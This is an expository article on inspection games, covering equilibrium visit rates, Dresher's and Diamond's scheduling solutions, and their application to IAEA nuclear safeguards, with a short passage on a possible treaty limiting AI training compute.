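# Inspection games and the scheduling of treaty inspections

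## What is an inspection game, and why did nuclear safeguards need one?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps an agreement. The inspectee may comply or may secretly break the agreement to gain something. The inspector cannot look everywhere all the time, and the inspectee plans around this. Analysts first built such models in the early 1960s to study arms control. The field then developed alongside nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Tax audits, pollution control and fare evasion have the same structure, as von Stengel (2016) notes in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

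An inspection game models checks on someone who may break a rule and try to hide it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes quality control, because a faulty part does not try to escape notice. It also excludes searches such as a destroyer's hunt for a submarine, because the submarine breaks no rule by hiding. A factory can check quality by testing every hundredth item, but if an inspector always arrives on the first Monday of the month, the inspectee can plan violations between visits.

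### The two-by-two game

Suppose the inspectee has one chance to violate and, for now, that every visit catches any violation under way. The inspectee gains 1 from a missed violation, loses 9 from a caught one, and gets 0 for complying. The inspector loses 1 for each visit and 25 for a missed violation. A caught violation loses the inspector 5 in addition to the 1 for the visit, because the inspector would prefer no violation.

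| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | inspector −1, inspectee 0 | inspector −6, inspectee −9 |
| Inspector stays away | inspector 0, inspectee 0 | inspector −25, inspectee +1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the inspectee complies, and the visits waste money. If the inspector then stops visiting, the inspectee violates, and the inspector wants to visit again. The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

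Let p be the probability of a visit. An inspectee who violates gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 9 with probability p, for an average of 1 − 10p. Compliance brings 0, so the inspectee is indifferent when p = 1/10. A violation gains 0.5 on average when p is 5% and loses 1 on average when p is 20%. For any gain d and penalty b, the break-even probability is d/(b + d).

Now let q be the probability that the inspectee violates. An inspector who visits loses 1 for certain and a further 5 with probability q. An inspector who stays away loses 25 with probability q. The expected losses are equal when 1 + 5q = 25q, so q = 1/20. The game's equilibrium is p = 1/10 and q = 1/20, where neither side can do better by changing its plan alone.

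The equation for the violation rate q contains neither the inspectee's gain nor the penalty. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 cuts the visit rate to 1/100 but leaves the violation rate at 1/20. The inspector's average loss also stays at 1.25, because missing more violations cancels out the savings from fewer visits. The violation rate does change when the inspector's own payoffs change. If a visit costs 0.5 instead of 1, the rate halves to 1/40. Each side's probabilities have to keep the other side indifferent, so a harsher penalty only lets the inspector visit less often.

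This holds for an inspector who cannot make a binding promise. Suppose instead that the inspector can announce a visit rate of 11% and the inspectee believes it. The inspectee would then lose 0.1 on average by violating, so it complies, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1.25 to 0.11. Game theorists call this ability commitment, or leadership, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, regard it as a natural fit for inspection problems. With commitment, a harsher penalty does help, because a lower visit rate is then enough to secure compliance.

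*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) solves the game for ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the operator checks a passenger with probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who ride without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A bigger fine therefore reduces fare dodging. This doesn't contradict the rule about penalties, because the operator keeps the fine, which makes it one of the inspector's payoffs. A treaty inspector, by contrast, earns nothing from a violation.

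The Munich case is also a rough test of the theory, which predicts that in equilibrium the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. A newspaper reported in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was mainly because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not purely random. That is plausible, but he offers it as speculation. Laboratory tests of the two-by-two game provide cleaner evidence about the theory.

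### The value of a game

In many of the timing models, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Such a game has a value, which is the average result each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does.

An inspector can visit only one of two stores, and an inspectee will steal from one of them. If the inspector is at the other store, the inspectee gets 3 from the large store or 1 from the small one. If they choose the same store, the inspectee gets nothing. An inspector who visits the large store with probability 3/4 limits the inspectee to an average of 3/4 at either store (3 × 1/4 at the large one, 1 × 3/4 at the small one). An inspectee who picks the large store with probability 1/4 gets at least 3/4 on average wherever the inspector goes, so the value of the game is 3/4. If the inspector always visited the large store, the inspectee could get 1 by stealing from the small one.

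In safeguards models, the payoff is often the detection delay, the time between the start of a violation and its detection, rather than money or material. The value of the game is then the average delay the inspector can achieve within budget.

### Two kinds of error

Inspectors can make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm, which has probability α, is a report of a violation where there is none. A miss, which has probability β (the non-detection probability), is a failure to notice a violation that has already begun. An inspector can usually make one less likely only by making the other more likely. To avoid ever raising a false alarm, for example, an inspector would have to ignore almost everything. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives 1% as a typical choice for α in the agency's statistical tests.

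An inspector who sometimes misses violations has to visit more often to deter them. In the two-by-two game, the probability that a visit takes place and detects the violation, p(1 − β), has to reach 1/10. The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for which the break-even visit rates would be 1/2, 1/5 and 1/9. If the detection probability were below 1/10, even visiting every time would not deter this inspectee.

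False alarms work through the inspector's side. Avenhaus solves a version in which visits are free but a false alarm costs the inspector e, a detected violation a, and a missed one c. When β is low enough for a visit to make violation unattractive, the equilibrium violation rate q satisfies

1/q = 1 + [(c − a)/e] × [(1 − β)/α].

With c = 25, a = 5, e = 1, β = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1 + 20 × 16 = 321, so the inspectee violates with probability 1/321, or about 0.3%. Doubling the false-alarm probability to 0.10 roughly doubles the violation rate, to 1/161. The penalty is again absent from the formula.

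### What safeguards have to achieve

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and obliges its non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. The standard agreement under the treaty gives safeguards two objectives: the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". It also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". The IAEA explained in an early article on quantifying the objectives that this phrase means it does not have to show what a state did with the missing material.

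These objectives already contain most of the elements of an inspection game, with an opponent who may hide a violation and an inspector who wants to deter violations as well as detect them. The inspector's effort is also limited, by law as well as by budget. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA must keep the number and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards need. Each year, a facility with very little material gets at most one routine inspection, and a reactor gets at most 50 person-days of inspection. The agreement also allows for a mixed strategy, because the agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. At fuel fabrication plants, it uses short-notice inspections on random dates and checks what it finds against operating data the plant has already declared.

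Diplomats and political scientists have often objected that the approach insults states that have ratified the treaty. The IAEA once wrote that the deterrent effect of safeguards matters in very few real cases, if any. Avenhaus answers that to show that compliance is an equilibrium, one has to work out what a state would get by cheating. Considering that possibility is part of the proof and does not imply suspicion of any particular state.

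The payoffs are harder to establish. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", and it is difficult to see how anyone could measure what a bomb is worth to a government or how much sanctions would hurt it. The 1 and the 9 above are invented. Avenhaus and Krieger deal with this by separating the question of timing from that of deterrence. If one assumes that a violation will happen and asks only how soon the inspector can find it, the answer depends on technical quantities such as the number of inspections and β. Payoffs for gain and punishment are needed when one asks whether the inspectee will violate at all. The results on timing are therefore better grounded than the results on deterrence.

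### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA's current values are 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, and 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium, and for thorium it is 20 tonnes.

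How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion of nuclear material depends on the conversion time, which the IAEA defines as the time needed to turn a given form of that material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
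| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%; thorium | 3–12 months |

The estimates are conservative because they assume that the state has already built the conversion plants, tested the processes and finished every non-nuclear part of the weapon, and because they leave out the time for transport and final assembly.

The agency uses these figures to set an inspection goal for each facility. To meet it, the agency must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period (the quantity component) and that there was no abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity all at once, during the calendar year (the timeliness component). Except at the smallest facilities, the timeliness goal for the material determines how often inspectors come. Under the previous edition of the glossary, quoted in *Adequacy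 of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time was supposed to roughly match conversion time, but could be longer in a state where the agency had found no sign of undeclared activity. The 2022 edition defines detection time more loosely, as the time available to detect a step on a state's path to weapon material. This follows the agency's move from uniform rules for each type of facility to a separate plan for each state. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) examines how that move affects timely detection.

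Two kinds of inspection serve the two components. At the end of an accounting period, the operator takes stock of everything on site and the IAEA verifies the result. This report calls that a full inventory check. Interim inspections take place between these checks, are lighter, and exist mainly to shorten the detection delay. The models assume that a full check always reveals an earlier violation and that an interim inspection misses it with probability β. The first assumption is generous, because a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk never measures its stock exactly, so material accounting has to separate theft from measurement error.

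If the only inspection is one full check a year, a state that removes plutonium metal just after the check has nearly twelve months before anyone notices, while the conversion time is 7–10 days. Interim inspections are needed to detect the removal sooner. When to schedule them depends on the inspector's goal, and the treaty language supports two readings of that goal.

Avenhaus and Krieger connect "early detection" with an inspector who wants the shortest possible delay, and "timely detection" with one who wants to beat a deadline, the critical time. In the deadline version, the inspector wins if detection comes before the critical time and loses otherwise, no matter how late it is. The same plans can rank in opposite order under the two aims. Suppose plan A always finds a violation after 5 weeks, while plan B finds it after 2 weeks half of the time and after 12 weeks the other half. Plan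 A has the shorter average delay, 5 weeks against 7. But if the critical time is 3 weeks, plan A always fails and plan B works half of the time. A deadline makes sense when the harm arrives all at once, as with a finished weapon, but it depends heavily on the estimate of the critical time.

### From test bans to computing

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history of the field into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, the work concerned a ban on nuclear tests and was mostly game theory, with little attention to measurement error. In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher published his game of a few inspections spread over many periods, and in 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned a study of statistical methods for arms control. The NPT then made accounting for material the central task from 1968 to about 1985, and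 analysts had to bring statistical decision theory into their models. Interest in how the political and technical sides of verification interact grew after 1985, with new treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and with the failures of the NPT system in Iraq and North Korea.

Nuclear safeguards have remained the main application of inspection games. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have every reason to promote the method, admit that inspection games played over time have been used much less for other treaties than they deserve, and that serious applications of game theory in general are still rare.

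A compute treaty would be a new case. It would be an agreement between states to limit the computing used for artificial intelligence (AI), with some way for the parties to check on one another. Its inspectors would track AI chips, which are processors designed to do many of an AI model's arithmetic operations at once. They would measure amounts of computing in FLOP, much as nuclear inspectors measure amounts of plutonium in kilograms. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The activity most likely to need a limit is the training run, in which a developer fits a model's internal parameters to data. For a large model, a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

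## How should a few inspections be spread over many periods?

In the two-by-two game, the inspectee has a single chance to violate. But most agreements run for years, so an inspector with a fixed quota of visits has to decide whether to use a visit now or save it for later. Dresher's 1962 game is the earliest known model of this choice. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) describe it in *Inspection and crime prevention* as a game about an arms treaty that one party wants to violate in secret while the other plans its inspections.

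The game lasts n periods, and the inspector can make m visits, with m smaller than n. In each period the inspector decides whether to visit and the inspectee decides whether to violate, neither knowing the other's choice in advance. The inspectee may violate at most once. A visit always catches a violation in the same period but never an earlier one. The inspectee knows m and sees every visit, so it can count how many are left. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for a missed one and 0 if the inspectee never violates. The inspectee's score is the negative of the inspector's.

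### Solving the game backwards

Let v(n, m) be the value of the game to the inspector when n periods and m visits remain. Two cases need no calculation. If no visits are left, the inspectee violates safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If the inspector has a visit for every remaining period, the inspectee complies and the value is 0. In all other cases, the two sides face this game in the current period:

| | Inspectee complies now | Inspectee violates now |
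|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
| Inspector stays away | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

A violation determines the payoffs immediately. If the inspectee complies, the game continues with one fewer period, and one fewer inspection if the inspector used one. The value of each game therefore depends only on the values of shorter games.

With two periods and one visit, the inspector must choose whether to visit now or wait. If the inspector visits now and the inspectee complies, one period remains with no visits left, which is worth −1 to the inspector. If the inspector waits and the inspectee complies, the visit covers the last period, which is worth 0. When the inspector visits now with probability p, the inspector's expected payoff is −p against compliance and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against a violation. The two are equal at p = 1/3, so v(2, 1) = −1/3.

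With three periods and one visit, visiting now when the inspectee complies is again worth −1 to the inspector, while not visiting leads to the two-period game just solved, worth −1/3. If the inspector visits in the first period with probability p, its average payoff is −p − (1 − p)/3 against compliance and 2p − 1 against a violation. These are equal at p = 1/4, so v(3, 1) = −1/2. The inspectee also violates in the first period with probability 1/4. If there is neither a visit nor a violation in that period, the two-period game follows, in which the inspector visits and the inspectee violates with probability 1/3 each in the first period. Overall, the inspector catches a violation 1/8 of the time and misses one 5/8 of the time, and the inspectee complies throughout 1/4 of the time.

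### Why the inspector randomises and holds visits back

In the three-period game, the visit falls in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and in the third with probability 1/2. Any fixed date would be worse for the inspector. If the inspectee knew the visit would come in period 2, for example, it would violate in period 1 or 3 and score 1 for certain.

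Choosing the date at random isn't enough if all three periods are equally likely, because the inspectee can wait for the visit and violate in the period after it. This works if the visit comes in period 1 or 2. If it hasn't come by period 3, the inspectee knows it is due and complies. With probabilities of 1/3 each, waiting earns the inspectee 2/3 on average. With probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, it earns only 1/2, the same as violating in the first period (3/4 − 1/4).

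The last period gets twice the probability of the others because the inspectee loses half as much from a failed wait as from a failed immediate violation. An inspectee who violates at once and meets the inspector gets −1 instead of +1, while one who waits in vain complies and gets 0 instead of +1. A failed wait therefore has to happen twice as often to make the two plans equally attractive.

To make waiting worthless, the inspector would always have to keep a visit for the last period. The other m − 1 visits would then have to cover the first n − 1 periods, and the inspectee could wait for those to run out instead. Repeating this argument shows that the inspector needs a visit for every period to remove the inspectee's chance of outlasting the quota.

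The inspectee's option not to violate matters a great deal. Avenhaus and Krieger compare Dresher's game, which allows this, with a 1976 model by Thomas and Nisgav, in which a smuggler must cross a strait on exactly one of n nights while customs has m patrols. Customs does best by giving each night the same chance of a patrol. With three nights and one patrol, the smuggler's average payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the inspectee in Dresher's game. A smuggler who has to cross by the last night gains nothing from watching the patrols, because waiting too long means certain capture.

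### The closed formula

Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i items from n, and let S(n, m) be the sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). Then

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / S(n, m),

and the probability of a visit in the current period is

p = S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m).

For three periods and one visit, C(2, 1) = 2, S(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and S(2, 0) = 1, which gives −1/2 and 1/4 as before. Dresher proved the formula for the value but, as von Stengel points out, did not work out the inspection probabilities.

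The formula is easy to verify. The rule that builds Pascal's triangle gives S(n, m) = S(n − 1, m − 1) + S(n − 1, m), so 1 − p equals S(n − 1, m) / S(n, m). Against a violation, the inspector averages p − (1 − p), or [S(n − 1, m − 1) − S(n − 1, m)] / S(n, m). The two sums in the numerator differ only by the term C(n − 1, m), so this average is −C(n − 1, m) / S(n, m). Against compliance, the inspector averages p × v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × v(n − 1, m). Substituting the formula for the shorter games gives −[C(n − 2, m − 1) + C(n − 2, m)] / S(n, m), which is the same number. The remaining step, which takes up most of von Stengel's proof, is to show that neither side has a fixed choice it would always prefer.

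The next table applies the formula to a year of twelve monthly periods. The last column gives the inspectee's average if the visits are hidden and the players fix their plans at the start. In Avenhaus and Krieger's solution for this case, the average is 1 − 2m/n. If that is negative, the inspectee complies and the average is 0.

| Visits per year | Probability of a visit in month 1 | Inspectee's average, observed visits | Inspectee's average, hidden visits |
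|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 |

With few visits, whether the inspectee can count them hardly matters, because a violation will probably go undetected either way. The difference is largest around six visits, where hidden visits are just enough to remove any gain from violating, while observed visits still leave the inspectee a gain of 0.18.

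The inspector also starts the year below the average rate. With eight visits for twelve months, an even spread would give month 1 a 0.67 probability of a visit, but the solution gives it 0.48. If p is this probability and the gain and penalty are both 1, an inspectee who violates at once earns 1 − 2p on average. This must equal the value of the game to the inspectee, which is above zero whenever there are fewer visits than periods, so p stays below 1/2, the break-even rate in the two-by-two game. Visits beyond that rate are worth more later in the year.

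The recursion keeps the calculation small even for long games. With 12 visits in 52 weeks, there are more than 200 billion possible sets of dates. But the recursion depends only on the numbers of weeks and visits left, so it requires solving just 480 two-by-two games.

### Other payoffs

Dresher's scores have two weaknesses. Under them, the inspectee loses exactly as much from a caught violation as it gains from a missed one, and the inspector is rewarded for catching a violation, although a treaty inspector would prefer compliance. In 1971 Höpfinger replaced these scores with general payoffs, and Avenhaus and Krieger give the full solution. The inspectee gains d from a missed violation and loses b from a caught one, while the inspector loses c from a missed violation and a smaller amount, a, from a caught one. Compliance is worth 0 to both.

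For the inspector's plan, the only change is that the sum S(n, m) becomes

C(n, 0)(b/d)^m + C(n, 1)(b/d)^(m − 1) + … + C(n, m).

The inspectee's average is then d × C(n − 1, m) divided by this sum. A harsher penalty makes the inspector hold visits back for longer. If there is only one visit, it is equally likely in every period except the last, where it is 1 + b/d times as likely. With the gain of 1 and penalty of 9 from the two-by-two game, an inspector with one visit over three periods uses it with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12, and the inspectee's average falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The average stays above zero however large the penalty is.

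As in the two-by-two game, the inspectee's plan depends only on the inspector's payoffs. With two periods and one visit, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability c/(2c − a). If the inspector loses c = 25 from a missed violation and a = 5 from a caught one, this probability is 5/9. The inspectee violates this often even though it earns only 1/11 on average, given a gain of 1 from a missed violation and a penalty of 9 for a caught one. If the inspector can commit to its probabilities, the inspectee instead complies for as long as visits remain, as Maschler showed in the 1960s.

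A visit that sometimes misses a violation has the same effect as a smaller penalty. If a visit misses with probability β, an inspectee who violates during one loses b(1 − β) − dβ on average, which replaces b as the effective penalty. With Dresher's payoffs and β = 0.2, the effective penalty is 0.6, and the inspectee's average payoff in the three-period game rises from 0.50 to 0.56. When β exceeds b/(b + d), the inspectee gains on average from violating during a visit, so it violates even if it knows a visit is coming. Holding visits back then has no benefit, and with two periods and one visit the inspector visits each period with probability 1/2.

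### Several violations

A state that wants a bomb may need several thefts, the last of which matters most. In von Stengel's game, the inspectee intends up to j violations, at most one per period. The first successful violation brings a reward r₁, the second r₂, and so on. If the inspector catches a violation, the game ends and the inspectee incurs a penalty of b times the reward it was trying to get, but it keeps its earlier rewards.

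The main theorem gives the inspectee's average as

[r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + … + rⱼC(n − j, m)] / S(n, m),

where S(n, m) is the sum with the penalty factor b in place of b/d. The inspector visits with the same probability, S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m), whatever the rewards and however many violations the inspectee intends. Dresher had solved the two extremes with equal rewards, one violation and as many as possible, without noticing that they call for the same inspections.

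Suppose an inspectee plans three thefts over twelve months, worth 1, 1 and 8, while the inspector has three visits and b = 1. The coefficients are 165, 120 and 84, and S(12, 3) is 299. The inspectee's average is (165 + 120 + 672)/299 = 3.2, out of a possible 10. If it could take everything in one theft worth 10, its average would be 5.5. Later rewards count for less because the inspectee must get past more possible visits to reach them, so stealing in stages makes sense only if something prevents a single large theft. In Hohzaki's 2011 smuggling model, which Avenhaus and Krieger summarise, a smuggler who can divide a cargo and faces the same detection probability for any amount also does best to send it all at once.

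The recursion assumes that both sides know after each period whether a violation took place, but an inspector who stayed away normally wouldn't know. With a single violation, this assumption is harmless because if the violation has already succeeded, nothing the inspector does will change the result, so the inspector can act as though it were still to come. For several violations, von Stengel relies on the fact that the visit probability doesn't depend on how many remain. The inspector would do the same thing with or without the missing information, so the solution still holds.

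The inspectee does gain some freedom when the inspector cannot tell whether it violated in an uninspected period. With three periods, one visit, two intended violations each worth 1, and b = 1, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 5/12. If no visit comes in that period, then under the recursion it violates in the second with probability 1/3, whether or not it violated in the first. When the inspector doesn't know which happened, only the average has to be 1/3. The inspectee could, for example, never violate in the second period after violating in the first, and violate with probability 4/7 after complying (7/12 × 4/7 = 1/3).

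The weak point is the assumption that the penalty is the same multiple of the reward for every violation. Von Stengel proves that without this proportionality, the best visit probability depends on which violation comes next. With two periods and one visit left and a fixed penalty of 1, the inspector should visit now with probability 1/3 if the next theft is worth 1, but 8/17 if it is worth 8. An inspector who doesn't know how many thefts have already happened can't tell which probability to use. Other states would probably react to the first stolen kilogram of plutonium much as they would to the last, so the condition is hard to meet for nuclear theft.

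### A violation that leaves no trace

In all these games, a visit finds a violation only if both happen in the same period. This is literally true of smuggling, because a patrol tonight cannot stop a boat that crossed last night. The periods need not be equal stretches of time. Avenhaus and Krieger note that each one can be any kind of event. Under a test ban, it could be an unexplained tremor, and the inspector would decide each time whether to use a visit on it.

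Stolen plutonium stays missing, so the rule needs a different justification in nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Krieger justify it by noting that each period can be as long as the critical time, so a visit in a later period comes too late to count. For irradiated fuel, with a critical time of one month, a year has twelve periods, and with Dresher's payoffs three visits leave the inspectee an average payoff of 0.55. For plutonium metal, with a critical time of ten days, a year has about 36 periods, and three visits leave the inspectee 0.84. The inspector would need about nine visits to bring this down to 0.52. The number of visits needed is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the critical time.

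This reading still puts the inspector at a disadvantage. A state whose theft is discovered a week after the deadline may face sanctions or worse before it has a usable weapon, yet in the game it receives the full reward. These games also omit the full inventory check at the end of the year, which would expose the theft even if earlier inspections missed it.

If, on the opposite assumption, every violation stayed detectable and only eventual detection mattered, scheduling would be trivial, because an inspector with one visit would save it for the last period and catch everything. Nuclear theft lies in between, because the evidence lasts but is less useful the later inspectors find it. A model of it has to keep the violation detectable and score the inspector by how long detection takes.

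## When should hidden inspections take place if a violation can start at any time?

Engineers met this problem in equipment maintenance before arms controllers took it up. A standby generator can fail without any outward sign, so only a check reveals the failure. In 1961 Derman asked when to make the checks if nobody knows how likely the machine is to fail at any given time. *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963) describes the owner as paying for each check and for an undetected failure. Without failure probabilities, the owner cannot calculate an average cost to minimise. Derman therefore used the minimax criterion, which means choosing the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost.

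Suppose a check costs 1, an undetected failure costs 1 per month, and a free final check takes place after 12 months. The owner stops checking once a check finds a failure. The worst moment for a failure is just after a check. With evenly spaced checks, a late failure costs more than an early one, because the owner has already paid for more checks. The best fixed schedule therefore has shorter gaps later on, with checks after 4.2, 7.4, 9.6 and 10.8 months. The worst case in every gap then costs 5.2, whereas four evenly spaced checks would have a worst case of 6.4.

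Later work differs mainly in how much the owner knows about when a failure will occur. In *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, Chipoyera (2017) puts Derman's model, in which the owner knows nothing, at one extreme and models with a known failure distribution at the other. Between them, Beichelt assumed that the owner knows the mean lifetime, and Roeloffs that the owner knows a single percentile of the distribution. Keller simplified the calculation in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* by treating frequent checks as a continuous density, and he too gave a minimax solution for unknown failure probabilities.

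Planning for the worst case is only a precaution when a machine might fail, but an inspectee would deliberately start a violation just after an inspection if it could. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) turned Derman's problem into a game by replacing the failing machine with an opponent.

### One hidden inspection

Diamond's game covers an accounting period of length T that begins and ends with a full inventory check. The inspector makes k interim inspections at times it chooses. The inspectee knows k but cannot observe the inspections. The game leaves deterrence aside and assumes that the inspectee starts one violation, at a time it chooses. Both sides fix their plans at the beginning. For now, every inspection catches any violation already under way. The inspectee's payoff is the time from the start of the violation to its detection, and the inspector's payoff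 is the negative of that. The payoffs no longer include the cost of inspections, because their number is fixed.

If there is one inspection and the inspectee knows its date, the inspector's best choice is the middle of the period. The inspectee then starts either at time 0 or just after the inspection, and the delay is T/2 either way. Choosing the date uniformly at random from the whole period doesn't help, because an inspectee that starts at time 0 still has an average delay of T/2 before the inspection.

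To find a better plan, let q(s) be the probability per unit of time that the inspection takes place at time s. Suppose the inspectee considers starting a short time ds later than s. It loses ds of delay by waiting. But with probability q(s)ds the inspection falls in that short time, and the violation then lasts until the final full check, which adds T − s. The inspectee is indifferent when q(s)(T − s) = 1, so

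q(s) = 1/(T − s).

The density rises with s because a violation that starts just after a late inspection has less time left to run. The probability that the inspection has taken place by time s is ln[T/(T − s)]. This probability reaches 1 at the cut-off s = T(1 − 1/e), or about 0.632T, so the inspection always takes place by then.

An inspectee that starts at the cut-off has certainly missed the inspection, so its violation goes undetected for the remaining T/e. Starting earlier gives the same average delay, and starting later gives a shorter one. The inspector can therefore keep the average delay to at most T/e, or about 0.368T, whatever the inspectee does.

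The inspectee has to make the inspector indifferent too. Let G(s) be the probability that the violation has started by time s, and g(s) its density. If the inspector postpones the inspection from s to s + ds, it finds any violation already under way ds later, which matters with probability G(s). In return, it catches a violation that starts during ds, which would otherwise have lasted for T − s. The two effects balance when G(s) = (T − s)g(s). The solution that reaches 1 at the cut-off is

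G(s) = (T/e)/(T − s).

At s = 0 this is 1/e, so the inspectee starts the violation immediately with a probability of about 37% and otherwise starts at a random time before the cut-off. This plan guarantees the inspectee an average delay of at least T/e, which is therefore the value of the game.

In a twelve-month period, the inspection comes within the first 7.6 months and the average delay is 4.4 months. The chance of an inspection is 9% in the first month and 18% in the seventh. In Dresher's game the last period had the highest probability of a visit, but here the last 4.4 months have no interim inspection because the violation remains detectable and the final full check covers them.

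### Drawing the dates from one random number

To use this plan, the inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and inspects at

t = T(1 − e^(−u)).

With T = 12 months and u = 0.5, the inspection comes after 4.7 months. A simpler rule is almost as good. If the inspector picks the date uniformly at random from the first 71% of the period, the inspectee can keep a violation undetected for at most 0.414T on average, or 5.0 months, compared with 4.4 months under the optimal rule.

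For several inspections, Diamond's solution still needs only one random number. In the formula for t, a small increase in u moves the inspection later by that increase times T − t, the gap to the next check. When there are several inspections, the same rule applies to each, with the gap measured to the inspection that follows it. The reasoning is also the same, because an inspectee that waits loses a little delay for certain and has a small chance of gaining a whole gap. The latest possible date for one inspection must also be the earliest possible date for the next.

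Diamond expresses these conditions through a series of functions. The first two are

h₁(x) = e^x and h₂(x) = e^x(e − x).

Each later function satisfies hₙ′ = hₙ − hₙ₋₁ and starts where the previous one ended, so hₙ(0) = hₙ₋₁(1). With two inspections, the dates are

first inspection: T[1 − h₂(1 − u)/h₂(1)]

second inspection: T[1 − h₁(1 − u)/h₂(1)].

Here h₂(1) = e(e − 1), or about 4.671. For u = 0.5, h₂(0.5) is 3.657 and h₁(0.5) is 1.649. In a twelve-month period, the inspections therefore take place at 12 × (1 − 3.657/4.671) = 2.6 months and 12 × (1 − 1.649/4.671) = 7.8 months.

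| Random number u | First inspection (months) | Second inspection (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The first inspection always falls in the first 5.0 months and the second between 5.0 and 9.4 months. A single draw sets both dates, so they move together and stay well apart. If the dates were drawn independently, they could fall close together and leave most of the year uncovered.

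The inspector has to keep only u secret. Publishing the formulas does no harm, because they hold the average delay to the value of the game whatever the inspectee does.

An inspector may be limited to certain dates, such as the ends of months. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solves this version for one inspection. If the possible dates are the ends of the first eleven months of a year, the inspector chooses the first month with probability 1/11, the second with probability 1/10, and so on up to 1/5 for the seventh, with the remaining 6% on the eighth. The average delay is 4.7 months, only slightly more than with a free choice of date. Krieger calculates that the average delay falls from 50% of the period with two possible dates to 39.8% with ten and 37.1% with a hundred, so an inspector gains little from having more than a few dozen dates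 to choose from.

### What secrecy is worth

With k inspections, the value of Diamond's game is T/hₖ(1). For large k this is very close to T/(2k + 2/3), and the approximation is already accurate to three decimal places at k = 2. The table compares the game's value with the result of k evenly spaced inspections on dates the inspectee knows. An inspectee who knows the dates starts the violation just after an inspection and goes undetected for a whole gap, T/(k + 1).

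| Interim inspections (k) | Average delay, hidden | Worst delay, evenly spaced and known | The same in months for T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368T | 0.500T | 4.4 against 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.214T | 0.333T | 2.6 against 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.150T | 0.250T | 1.8 against 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.079T | 0.143T | 0.9 against 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.041T | 0.077T | 0.5 against 0.9 |
| Large k | T/(2k + 2/3) | T/(k + 1) | |

Secrecy roughly halves the delay because an inspectee that doesn't know the dates can't time a violation to start right after an inspection. On average, the violation starts about halfway between two inspections, so the delay is about half the gap. The reduction is smaller when there are few inspections, because the inspectee still knows when the full inventory checks take place. With one interim inspection, secrecy cuts the delay by only 26%.

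An inspector needs six evenly spaced known inspections to do at least as well as with three hidden ones. To cut the delay to a month in a one-year period, the inspector needs eleven known inspections or six hidden ones.

However, six months is the longest a violation can run with a known inspection at mid-year, while 4.4 months is only the average delay with one hidden inspection. If both sides follow Diamond's solution for one hidden inspection, the delay exceeds six months about 26% of the time, mostly when the inspection comes early and the violation starts soon afterwards. An inspector whose critical time is six months should prefer the known date, while one that wants the shortest average delay should prefer the hidden one.

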